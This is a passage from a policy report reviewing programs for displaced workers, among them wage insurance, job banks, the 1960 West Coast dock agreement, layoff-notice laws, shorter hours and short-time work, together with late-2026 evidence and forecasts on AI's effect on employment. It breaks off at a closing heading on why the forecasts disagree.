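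Over the first two years, workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job. The effect on employment had disappeared by the fourth year, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more, or about 26%, not counting the insurance payments. They gained mainly by going back to work sooner. The study found no sign that the payments encouraged people to settle for worse jobs, as critics had feared. Extra tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits more than covered the cost.

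Without the correction for disability benefits, the gain is much smaller, at about $10,000, according to a graph published with NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024). The study also cannot show what wage insurance would do for people much younger than 50. If far more people were eligible, some might take jobs that other unemployed people would have filled.

The effect of wage insurance depends heavily on its rules. Canada tested a more generous payment, 75% of the pay gap, in a randomized trial in five cities. It had only a modest effect, partly because people had to find full-time work within 26 weeks. More than 40% of the eligible Americans who found new jobs took longer than that. A German program for older workers required people to apply before starting the new job, and few used it.

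### Matching people with jobs

The commission imagined a national computer network that would let employers search for workers from terminals in their own offices. Job seekers would use it through an employment office, a union or a private agency. Two of the union leaders and Whitney Young wanted the president to make government contractors list their vacancies with the public employment service. President Nixon imposed this requirement in 1971.

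The Labor Department built parts of the network. Baltimore opened the first computerized job bank in 1968, and many other cities soon followed. For years, though, most job banks did little more than print daily lists of vacancies. Joseph Ullman and George Huber studied them in the early 1970s and found little evidence that they got more people into work. A national job bank went online in 1995, but the government closed it in 2007, when private websites were offering much the same service.

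Online job searching took time to become useful. Peter Kuhn and Mikal Skuterud found that around 1999, people who looked for work online did not find it faster than similar people who didn't search online. By 2005–08, according to Kuhn and Hani Mansour, online searchers were unemployed for about 25% less time. Those searchers may have differed from other job seekers in ways the researchers could not see, but the change over time suggests the websites had improved.

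Congress never made the employment service a federal agency. The states have run it since 1933, except during and just after World War II, so nobody knows whether the commission was right to expect a federal service to do better.

Black, Smith and colleagues (2003), in *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?*, studied people in Kentucky who seemed likely to use up their unemployment benefits. The state required some of them to attend job-search sessions or training, and when there were too few places, it chose at random among people with the same risk score. Those it chose claimed benefits for about two weeks less than those it didn't choose, and earned about $1,050 more over the next year. Many stopped claiming soon after the letter telling them to attend arrived, before they had received any help. Some may have been in no hurry to find work until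 then.

Helping some people find jobs faster can make others find them more slowly. Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested this in France by randomly varying the share of young job seekers who were offered help in each of 235 areas. The help worked, but some of the gain came from displacing job seekers who did not get it, especially where jobs were scarce. This is what one would expect if the labor market works like a line, as the commission described it. Trials that compare only individuals, including the one under the Workforce Investment Act, can therefore exaggerate the benefit to the whole country.

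### Moving workers to jobs, or jobs to workers

The commission wanted to make permanent a pilot program that helped unemployed people move to jobs elsewhere. It thought fear of the unknown was probably a bigger obstacle than the cost of moving, so it suggested paying for families to visit the new town and helping them settle there. Congress never created a permanent program for everyone. Trade Adjustment Assistance covered 90% of the cost of moving or looking for work elsewhere, but Hyman reports that these payments made up less than 0.1% of its spending.

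The best evidence on relocation aid comes from Germany, where some employment offices were much more willing than others to pay for moves. Marco Caliendo and colleagues used this difference to estimate that people who moved with a subsidy got better-paid and more stable jobs than they would have otherwise. The estimate doesn't cover the many displaced workers who are unwilling to move.

The commission preferred to bring jobs to declining areas where possible. Its plan to put the Federal Reserve banks in charge was never adopted, but other regional programs were already under way. The Area Redevelopment Act of 1961 offered loans to firms in areas of high unemployment and trained workers for them. The program was too small to have had much effect, since it never trained more than about 12,000 people a year.

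The Appalachian Regional Commission, which Congress created in 1965, was much larger and spent most of its early money on highways. Andrew Isserman and Terance Rephann matched its 391 counties with similar ones elsewhere and found that income per person grew 17 percentage points more in Appalachia between 1969 and 1991. Some of that difference may have come from the 1970s coal boom. Taylor Jaworski and Carl Kitchens later estimated that the highways raised national income considerably, but that more than half of the gain went to places outside Appalachia. Neither study shows whether displaced miners got the new jobs.

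Communities hurt by trade got even less. Leibenluft reports that a fund for places that lost jobs because of the 1993 North American trade agreement received less than $45 million in total and took more than three years to start paying out.

### Results from other countries

In 2018, David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber combined the results of more than 200 studies of employment programs around the world. Training raised the share of participants in work by about 2 percentage points in the first year after a program ended, and by nearly 7 points in the second. Job search help had a smaller effect of 1 or 2 points, but it appeared right away. Women and the long-term unemployed gained more than average, and older workers gained less. The American results mostly fit this pattern, although personal help did better than usual in the Workforce Investment Act trial. Most of the studies did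 not use random assignment, and they seldom measured losses to other job seekers.

Denmark, which has one of the strongest systems, spent nearly 2% of its national income on employment programs before the pandemic, compared with about 0.1% in the United States. It combined these programs with generous unemployment benefits and fairly easy layoffs. Anders Humlum and colleagues studied Danish job seekers with a method much like Hyman's, using differences in how often caseworkers sent similar people to training. They found that classroom training raised employment by about 25% two years after a job loss, mainly by helping people change occupations. Workers whose old occupations were exposed to offshoring gained the most. A simple comparison of trainees with other job seekers again made training look much less useful.

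A randomized trial of job-search help in Denmark in 2005–06 required newly unemployed people to meet caseworkers often, and participants found jobs faster. But Pieter Gautier and colleagues found that other job seekers in the same areas then took longer to find work. They concluded that extending the program to everyone would do much less good than the trial suggested.

### Who gained from each program

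Most of the randomized evidence comes from disadvantaged job seekers, who had little pay to lose while they trained. The Workforce Investment Act trial included both disadvantaged and displaced workers. Trade Adjustment Assistance and its wage insurance are the only American programs in the table that researchers tested mainly on displaced mid-career workers, and neither study of gains was a true randomized trial.

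| Program | Tested mainly on | Gain | How soon | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training under the 1962 act | Disadvantaged adults, some displaced | $150 to $600 a year in 1960s dollars | Soon after training; men's gain then halved | Weak |
| Job Training Partnership Act | Disadvantaged adults and youths | About 10% for women, 5% for men, none for youths | Within 30 months | Strong |
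| Personal help, Workforce Investment Act | Disadvantaged and displaced adults | 7% to 20% over 30 months | Within 15 months | Strong, but ignores losses to others |
| Training money, Workforce Investment Act | Disadvantaged and displaced adults | No clear gain | None within 30 months | Inconclusive |
| Training built around employers | Low-paid adults and young people who passed screening | About 12% to 34% | Usually soon after training; years later at Project QUEST | Strong for people like these |
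| Trade Adjustment Assistance | Displaced workers, many in mid-career | From $3,300 a year less in the fourth year to $50,000 more over ten years | After about two years, if at all | Mixed |
| Wage insurance | Displaced workers aged about 50 | About $18,000 over four years | Within two years | Good, but from one main study |
| Required job-search help, Kentucky | People likely to use up unemployment benefits | About $1,050 in the first year | Almost at once | Strong, but from one state |
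| Relocation aid | Unemployed Germans willing to move | Better-paid, more stable jobs | After moving | Limited |
| Regional aid | Whole counties in Appalachia | Income per person grew 17 points more | Over two decades | Weak for displaced workers |

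## Did shorter hours, advance notice and negotiated change work?

Negotiated change worked well on the West Coast docks in the 1960s, where employers paid dockworkers for the right to use new machines and methods. Advance notice seems to help the people who get it, but the American law on notice does not cover most large layoffs. Cutting the standard working week created few jobs or none, and retiring older workers early did not reduce youth unemployment. Short-time work, in which the government replaces part of the pay workers lose when their hours are cut, has saved jobs in recessions but is less suited to a permanent loss of tasks.

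### What the commission asked of employers

The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress devoted a chapter of its 1966 report to employers and unions because private firms supplied more than four-fifths of wage and salary jobs. It thought most technological changes affected few people and varied too much for a general law to handle well. Of the about 8 million people who changed employers in 1961, 40% had no spell of unemployment and another 25% were working again within four weeks. But only about a third of these moves followed an involuntary job loss, so the figures make displacement look easier than it was.

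The commission wanted firms to shrink where possible by not replacing people who retire or quit. It also wanted them to plan these reductions for good times. Firms that keep unneeded jobs during a boom often cut them in the next recession, when new jobs are hardest to find.

Where layoffs were unavoidable, the commission asked for an "early warning system" and paid time off to look for work. Employers feared that workers who knew they were losing their jobs would work less hard or leave early. The commission thought recent research had largely disproved the fear that they would leave early, especially if doing so meant giving up severance pay. It observed that the United States was the only industrialized country that let large plants close without notice, but it urged employers to give notice and did not propose a law requiring it.

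Losing a job usually meant losing health insurance too, and often a pension. The commission hoped more benefits would become portable between jobs, but took no position on whether this was happening fast enough. In 1974 Congress required private pension plans to let workers with enough years of service keep the pension they had earned, and created a fund to insure pensions. Since 1986 most laid-off workers at firms with 20 or more employees have been able to stay on the firm's health plan for 18 months, though they usually have to pay the whole premium.

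### The West Coast dock agreement of 1960

The commission called collective bargaining an excellent way to manage change but said it had sometimes "failed spectacularly". The best-known success was an agreement that the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union made with West Coast shipping companies on October 18, 1960.

Dockworkers had protected their jobs with rules that slowed the work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966) describes the main ones. Cargo that arrived on a pallet had to be set down on the pier and moved to another pallet before it could go aboard. For many goods, a crane load could not exceed 2,100 pounds. Employers had to assign eight men to the hold at each hatch, though only four worked at a time.

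The union gave up double handling. It kept the weight limit only where men still built and moved loads by hand, and it accepted a minimum of four men in the hold, with more for cargo handled by hand. Employers could bring in labor-saving machines without union opposition, but they could not lay off registered dockworkers because of them or make individuals work faster.

In return, the employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years. With $1.5 million from an earlier deal, this made a $29 million fund. The yearly payment was about 5% of what the employers spent on dock labor in 1960. About $3 million a year was for early retirement, lump sums at retirement and death benefits, according to *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979). The other $2 million guaranteed dockworkers' pay if new methods reduced their work below 35 hours a week.

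The guarantee covered only fully registered workers, not probationary or casual ones. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) also states that the guarantee did not apply if work fell because of a decline in trade rather than mechanization.

The fund never had to make up lost hours, because trade grew faster than productivity. The table uses Keesling's figures, which count each ton of dry bulk cargo, such as grain, as a fifth of a ton.

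| | 1960 | 1966 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo (millions of tons) | 19.9 | 31.2 | 56.5 |
| Hours worked (millions) | 23.8 | 26.7 | 12.0 |
| Tons per hour | 0.84 | 1.17 | 4.70 |

By 1966, dockworkers were handling 40% more cargo an hour, but they worked more hours in total than in 1960. The trustees divided the unused guarantee money among 8,726 men, who got $1,223 each. The employers did much better, gaining $120 million after paying for the fund, according to an estimate Keesling cites. He also cites the economist Paul Hartman, who found that ending the old rules contributed more to the early gains than new machines did.

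The big loss of work came later, with shipping containers. Total hours fell by more than half between 1966 and 1977, while cargo grew by about 80%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977) reports that the number of union dockworkers, clerks and foremen fell from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975. This 31% decline averaged only about 2% a year, so the union and employers could protect the regular workforce by restricting new hiring. The people who lost most were probably those who would otherwise have been hired, and no fund paid them anything.

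The labor peace under the agreement did not last. Its 1966 successor raised the payment at retirement to as much as $13,000 but dropped the pay guarantee, just before containers made it valuable. In July 1971 the union began a strike that closed the ports for 134 days. According to the Bureau's *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969—July 1975* (1974), the main issue was who would pack and unpack containers, because warehouse workers in another union were doing much of that work. The settlement guaranteed fully registered workers 36 hours' pay a week and probationary workers 18.

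### Where bargaining went badly

On the East and Gulf coasts, dockworkers and employers faced the same machines but fought over nearly every contract. Stowe, in *Problems of Collective Bargaining and Dispute Settlement*, describes a decade in which each renewal led to a strike and then a court order sending the men back to work for 80 days. All but one of the strikes resumed when the order expired. New York's dockworkers eventually accepted smaller gangs in return for guaranteed yearly pay, a bargain much like the one in the West.

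New York's newspapers fared worse. In December 1962 the printers' union went on strike over pay and over punched tapes that could run typesetting machines automatically. The strike shut the city's seven main daily papers for 114 days, and by 1967 four of them had disappeared. The strike was not the only cause, because television and the move to the suburbs were also taking the papers' readers and advertisers. In 1974, when there were far fewer newspapers left to work for, the printers gave the *Times* and the *Daily News* a free hand to automate, and about 1,800 printers got jobs for life.

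The western dockworkers bargained before most of the machines arrived, while employers still needed their consent and could expect large savings. A union can trade its consent for concessions only if it can withhold that consent. Most American workers whose tasks AI can do lack that power, since only about 6% of private-sector employees belong to a union.

### The 1988 law on notice

Congress did not require notice of layoffs until 1988, when it passed the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act. Under the act's basic rule, employers with at least 100 employees must give 60 days' notice of a layoff that affects at least 50 people at one site (SHRM, *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*, 2025).

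The law excludes many layoffs. Part-time and recently hired workers do not count toward the thresholds. Unless a plant or a whole unit is closing, a layoff of fewer than 500 people counts only if it affects at least a third of the workers at the site. A firm could therefore dismiss 300 of the 1,000 people in an office without notice. Employers can also give less notice after a natural disaster or a business shock they could not reasonably foresee, or if they are closing a plant and notice would have ruined their chance of raising money to save it.

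No agency enforces the law, so workers have to sue, and they can usually win at most 60 days' pay and benefits. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, looked at 8,350 large layoffs and closures from 2001. Only 24% appeared to meet the law's thresholds, and employers gave notice in about 36% of those, or about one in 12 of the total. John Addison and McKinley Blackburn found in 1994 that workers were hardly more likely to get notice after the law took effect than before.

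Advance notice seems to help workers who receive it. Ronald Ehrenberg and George Jakubson found in 1988 that it made displaced workers more likely to go straight into another job, but did little to shorten unemployment for those who did not find one in time. Employers who gave notice voluntarily may have treated their workers better in other ways, which would exaggerate the benefit. Jonas Cederlöf and colleagues avoided this problem in a newer study by using Swedish rules that entitled workers over 55 to more notice. They found that longer notice led to less time out of work and better-paid new jobs.

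### New York asks about automation

New York's own notice law is stricter. It covers firms with 50 or more full-time employees in the state and requires 90 days' notice. Since March 2025 the state has also asked employers whether automation contributed to a layoff (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*). An employer that answers yes must name the technology.

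After a little more than a year, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box, according to the National Law Review. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) also reported that no notices cited AI in the first year. But it cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in which American employers blamed AI for 142,393 announced job cuts between January and November 2026, 21% of the total.

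The two counts cover different places, periods and firms, so they do not have to match. Employers also have different incentives in each. A company that tells investors it is cutting jobs because of AI may sound efficient, even if the real reason is weak sales. The same company gains nothing by telling a state labor department, and an employment lawyer quoted by Giella said that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." The form would also leave out a firm that uses AI to avoid hiring, since it lays nobody off. So New York's count of zero is very weak evidence that automation is not reducing employment there.

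Other states are following anyway. Connecticut began asking a similar question in October 2026, and from July 2027 California will require employers to disclose layoffs caused by AI. California's labor department will publish quarterly totals, but Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the law leaves the existing thresholds and penalties unchanged. New York's legislature went further in June 2026 and passed a bill that could make businesses with more than 50 employees report every year on how AI affects their hiring, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The bill would cover even firms that have laid nobody off. In August its sponsors were still calling on the governor to sign it. Members of Congress have also proposed federal reporting.

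### Shorter working weeks

Union leaders in the 1960s wanted shorter hours to spread the work, but the commission could not agree on the idea. If a firm cuts its week from 40 hours to 35, it needs 14% more people to work the same total hours. But if it keeps weekly pay the same, each hour of labor also costs 14% more, and the firm may buy fewer hours. Expecting it to buy the same number at the higher price is a form of the lump-of-labor fallacy.

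France tried shorter hours twice. In 1982 it cut the standard week from 40 hours to 39 and kept most workers' weekly pay unchanged. Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz found that people who had been working 40 hours became 2% to 4% more likely to lose their jobs than similar people who already worked slightly less.

A larger cut, to 35 hours, began in 2000 for firms with more than 20 employees. Official estimates credited the policy with about 350,000 jobs, but the government had also cut payroll taxes for participating firms, which would have encouraged hiring by itself. Marcello Estevão and Filipa Sá compared large firms with small ones, which had to comply later, and found no gain in total employment. Matthieu Chemin and Etienne Wasmer studied Alsace-Moselle, where employers could count two extra local holidays toward the reduction. Hours fell by less there, but employment did no worse than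 in the rest of France.

In Germany, unions negotiated shorter hours industry by industry. The metalworkers went on strike in 1984 and reached a 35-hour week in 1995. Workers gained free time, and Jennifer Hunt found that hourly wages rose enough to protect their pay, but that employment did not increase and may have fallen.

In 1993, Volkswagen had about 30,000 more employees in Germany than it needed. Its workers accepted a 20% cut in hours and a substantial cut in yearly pay, and in return the company agreed not to lay them off. Shorter hours can save jobs when workers also accept lower pay, but many low-paid workers could not afford the loss of income.

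### Early retirement

In the 1970s and 1980s, several European governments encouraged older workers to retire early, partly to free up jobs for young people. Britain's Job Release Scheme, which began in 1977, paid people to leave work a few years early if their employer hired an unemployed person. France lowered its normal pension age from 65 to 60 in 1983.

A study of 12 rich countries led by Jonathan Gruber and David Wise found no sign that youth employment rose when older workers left their jobs. Where more older people worked, more young people tended to work too. Economic booms help both groups, but the researchers found much the same after allowing for the state of the economy. Early retirement also leaves fewer workers to pay for more pensions, and higher taxes on labor can discourage hiring.

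Within a firm, however, older workers who stay on can keep younger people from being hired for a time. Tito Boeri and colleagues found that after Italy suddenly raised its pension age in 2011, firms whose older staff had to stay on hired fewer young people. Early retirement can therefore help a shrinking firm avoid layoffs, as it did on the docks, without creating jobs in the economy as a whole.

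### Short-time work

Under short-time work, a firm that has lost orders cuts everyone's hours instead of dismissing some of its staff. In Germany the government usually replaces 60% of lost take-home pay, or 67% for parents. About 1.5 million Germans were on short-time work at the peak in 2009. Output fell by more than 5% that year, but unemployment barely rose. The subsidy explains only part of this, because firms had also cut overtime and let workers use up extra hours they had saved in earlier years. Almut Balleer and colleagues estimated that the scheme's permanent rules saved jobs, while the measures the government added during the crisis did little.

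Shorter hours work better as a response to a temporary loss of work than to a permanent one. Suppose a factory loses 30% of its orders for a year. Cutting hours by 30% keeps the trained workforce together, so the firm does not have to find and train new people when orders return. If software permanently takes over 30% of the work, the lost hours never come back. The government must then pay for those hours indefinitely or stop paying and let the layoffs happen. In the meantime, workers have less reason to look for jobs that are more likely to last.

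Evidence from Italy fits this reasoning. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found that short-time work subsidies saved many jobs there after 2008, but the slump lasted for years and most of the benefit disappeared when the subsidies ended. The subsidies also kept workers in weak firms and slowed hiring by stronger ones nearby.

Short-time work could still give a firm time to shrink by attrition. If 5% of its staff leave each year and it replaces none of them, its workforce falls by 30% in about seven years. Few governments would subsidize reduced hours for that long, and the subsidy would not help young people looking for their first job while the firm was not hiring.

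## What do current data and forecasts say about AI and jobs?

As of December 2026, AI has not caused mass unemployment in the United States, but employers are hiring fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to it. Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI has caused. Forecasts for the next decade range from almost no effect to the loss of nearly 100 million American jobs. Forecasters disagree largely about how capable AI will become and how quickly employers will adopt it.

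### The national figures

Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.4% at the end of 2025. But the labor force shrank by a million people over the year, and employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, though analysts had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). If those million people had stayed in the labor force without finding work, the rate would be about 4.6%. Retirement and lower immigration probably explain much of the labor force's decline, so it is not good evidence that AI is displacing workers.

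Hourly pay rose by 3% over the year, while prices rose by 3.7%. This casts doubt on the view of one economist Rainey quotes, who called the November figures "awesomely strong" on the grounds that almost everyone who wants a job already has one. If workers were that scarce, wages should be rising faster than prices.

Recent college graduates are doing worse than the average worker. *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 at 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026. That was the lowest rate in more than a year, but still above the 3.6% recorded in March 2019. Of the recent graduates who had jobs, 42.5% were in occupations that usually do not require a degree, though some of those jobs pay well.

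The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter. That rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years, and a little below the 2.5% a year that the automation commission calculated for the nonfarm economy between 1947 and 1965. By the commission's test, productivity growth shows no sharp break, though a technology would not show up in that test until it was widely used.

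The labor share, meaning employees' pay and benefits, was 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and the year is on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929, according to the International Business Times (December 2026). Only part of the rest goes to owners of capital, since it also includes the earnings of the self-employed, taxes on production, and depreciation of buildings and machines. The labor share began falling about two decades before chatbots appeared, so AI cannot have caused most of the decline.

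### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. They followed a fixed set of firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million workers from January 2021 to June 2026, sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, and compared workers of the same age across the groups.

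Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap.

This gap arose because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with those tasks. Base pay hardly changed, though the data exclude bonuses and stock.

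The gap has widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. An earlier edition of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) reported 16%, but that figure isn't comparable with the new 19% because it came from a model that allowed for shocks to each firm.

Losses of this size barely show up in national figures. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall in employment among that 57% removes at most 0.6% of all jobs in the sample, while total employment there grew by 6%. The study found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

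The effect may also be smaller outside ADP's client firms, which tend to be large. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2022 to 2024 with the American Community Survey, a large government survey. They found a gap of 2.2 percentage points between the most and least exposed young workers, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. This is the best reason to be cautious about the 19% figure.

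### Other studies

Unemployment figures for new graduates have not confirmed the payroll results. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in education. They focused on June to August, when most graduates start looking for work. Unemployment in this group was 7.3% in the summer of 2026, compared with 7.8% in 2024 and 6.3% in 2022, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). It had not risen significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points without changing the conclusion.

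Both studies could be right. If a graduate can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead, employment in an exposed occupation falls, but the graduate is not unemployed. *Graduating Into Disruption*, a Census Bureau paper by Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), found losses of this kind. It measured each college major's exposure by the jobs its graduates used to take, and then tracked later graduates. Those from the most exposed majors were at first 5 percentage points less likely to be employed and earned 13% less, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries, according to the Census Bureau's summary.

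The Budget Lab at Yale University compares how quickly the mix of occupations is changing now with how quickly it changed after office computers and the internet arrived. According to its October 2025 findings, reproduced in beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), the mix was changing slightly faster than in those periods, but the change had begun before AI was widely used. Exposure to AI had no apparent relationship with employment or unemployment. A later edition reached much the same conclusion, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. These results are good evidence against economy-wide upheaval, but a measure covering workers of all ages would probably miss job losses concentrated among a few million young people.

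In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who had not, and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours of more than about 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their time. The Danish records are more complete than any available in the United States, but they end in 2024, when AI systems could do much less than they can now.

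*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) found the opposite pattern to the payroll data. It compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and estimated that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in those with heavy AI use, with no detectable effect on employment. The effect was largest for low-paid service workers. Inflation and changes in the minimum wage also affect low-paid workers most, so AI may not be the cause. Edlich and Slok work for Apollo, an investment firm.

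Layoffs may be another sign that AI is affecting jobs. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses claims for unemployment benefits to track job losses in occupations exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say its early results suggest more layoffs among exposed workers with college degrees.

### Interest rates, over-hiring or AI?

The timing of the slowdown makes it hard to blame AI alone. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and higher rates discourage firms from expanding. Many technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic. AEI, a conservative think tank, lists this over-hiring and tariff uncertainty among the rival explanations for graduates' difficulties.

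According to The Economist, two Google economists, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, found that job postings in occupations exposed to AI fell as sharply for senior workers as for junior ones, and that the fall began before ChatGPT's release. If AI were replacing beginners in particular, junior postings should have fallen further. Google sells AI, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Morgan Frank and colleagues also found that exposed workers' prospects began to worsen before ChatGPT. Olson (2026) points out in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* that recent graduates' unemployment rate rose above the rate for all workers even earlier, in 2019.

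Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. The gap between the most and least exposed young workers stayed at 18 percentage points after they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. However, their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on office work. Excluding technology firms also made little difference.

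The timing of the decline in young people's employment is stronger evidence against over-hiring as the cause. During the pandemic, employment of young people in the jobs most exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and by November 2022 it had fallen back to its 2018–19 level. If firms had only been correcting earlier over-hiring, the decline should have stopped there. But it continued for more than three years, even after interest rates had peaked and begun to fall, and reached about 17 points below the 2018–19 level.

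The effect of education is harder to separate from that of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to 9 points. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as worse schooling during the pandemic. But AI is good at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect.

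Remote work is another possible explanation, because managers find it harder to train beginners they rarely meet. According to The Daily Upside, researchers at the New York Fed attributed to remote work 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic. That rise was small, from 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25, so remote work would account for about 0.4 percentage points. In the ADP data, allowing for remote work reduced the gap only from 18 points to 15.

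The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* attributes young people's trouble finding work to weak hiring across industries. Employers are hiring fewer people and workers are staying in their jobs, which hurts anyone looking for a first job. But weak hiring overall does not explain why young people in AI-exposed occupations have done so much worse than others their age.

Interest rates and over-hiring probably explain much of the weakness in 2022 and 2023 but little of what has happened since. AI is a plausible cause of some of the later decline in hiring. Nobody has yet shown how much, and the national effect could be well below the ADP figure.

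### Warnings of large losses

In May 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warned that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%, according to the America First Policy Institute's *AI and the Labor Market*. He published no calculation to support these figures. Amodei knows more than most people about what AI will soon be able to do, but that gives him no special knowledge of how employers will respond. His company sells AI to businesses, and a warning like this advertises its products' power, although it also invites regulation.

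Other executives disagree with him. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense", according to Fairlie and Wu. They also report that Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected more displacement by now than has occurred.

The largest figure came from the Democratic staff of the Senate's health, education and labor committee, led by Senator Bernie Sanders. Their October 2025 report said AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, or about six in ten. The estimate included 89% of fast-food workers, 64% of accountants and 47% of truck drivers.

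The staff produced these numbers by giving ChatGPT descriptions of occupations from a federal database and asking it to estimate how much of each one AI and automation could replace over the decade. Frey and Osborne, by contrast, asked specialists to label a sample of occupations by hand. A chatbot's answer is not a measurement, and as Lund and colleagues' example showed, it can vary greatly from one model to another. The Senate estimate also does not separately account for costs, prices or new jobs. It is best read as a rough estimate of exposure to AI and automation over the decade. Sanders used it to argue for a 32-hour week and a tax on robots.

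### Acemoglu's low estimate

Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It concerns productivity, in the sense of output for a given amount of labor and capital combined, not jobs. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would take over or assist by the average saving on each:

Productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

About 20% of tasks were exposed to AI, by his weighting, and he assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years. That gives 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments suggested that AI saved about 27% of labor costs, and since labor is only part of the cost of a task, the total saving was about 14.4%:

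0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI would raise productivity by a total of about 0.66% over a decade. The result depends heavily on the inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method with other published estimates and got a median of about 0.68 percentage points a year, or about ten times as much over the decade. Acemoglu assumes that AI could affect 20% of work tasks, based on judgments about the language models of 2023, and that automating 23% of those tasks would be profitable, based on a study of computer vision. His calculation also leaves out new products and faster scientific research. He has no AI product to sell, but he has argued for years that companies automate too much for too little benefit.

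### Banks, international bodies and surveys

Goldman Sachs, an investment bank that helps finance AI companies, estimated in August 2025 that wide adoption of AI would displace 6% to 7% of American workers and raise unemployment by about half a percentage point during the transition. Its economists combined exposure scores with the assumptions that adoption would take about ten years and that most displaced workers would find other jobs.

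Two international bodies have estimated how many jobs are exposed to AI without predicting how many would disappear, but journalists often repeat their estimates as forecasts. The International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2024 that AI would affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, and that roughly half of those might benefit from it. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2025 that a quarter of the world's workers were in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, but only 3.3% were in the most exposed category.

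The World Economic Forum, which large companies fund, asks employers about their plans and applies the answers to global employment. In 2023 it projected a net loss of 14 million jobs by 2027. Its newest report projects a net gain of 89 million by 2032, of which AI accounts for only 400,000, according to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI (*Jobs & economy*). Because the method's result changed from a loss to a gain within a few years, it is not a firm basis for policy.

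In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 senior managers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. On average, the managers expected AI to reduce their firms' employment by only 0.7% over three years. They know their own budgets but not how many jobs new firms will create.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make forecasts more accurate, asked economists what would happen if AI advanced very rapidly. The economists predicted that the share of American adults working or looking for work would fall from about 62% to about 55% by 2050, and they attributed roughly half of that fall to AI. This is a large fall, but it is far smaller than the Senate staff's estimate and over a much longer period.

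### Why the forecasts disagree

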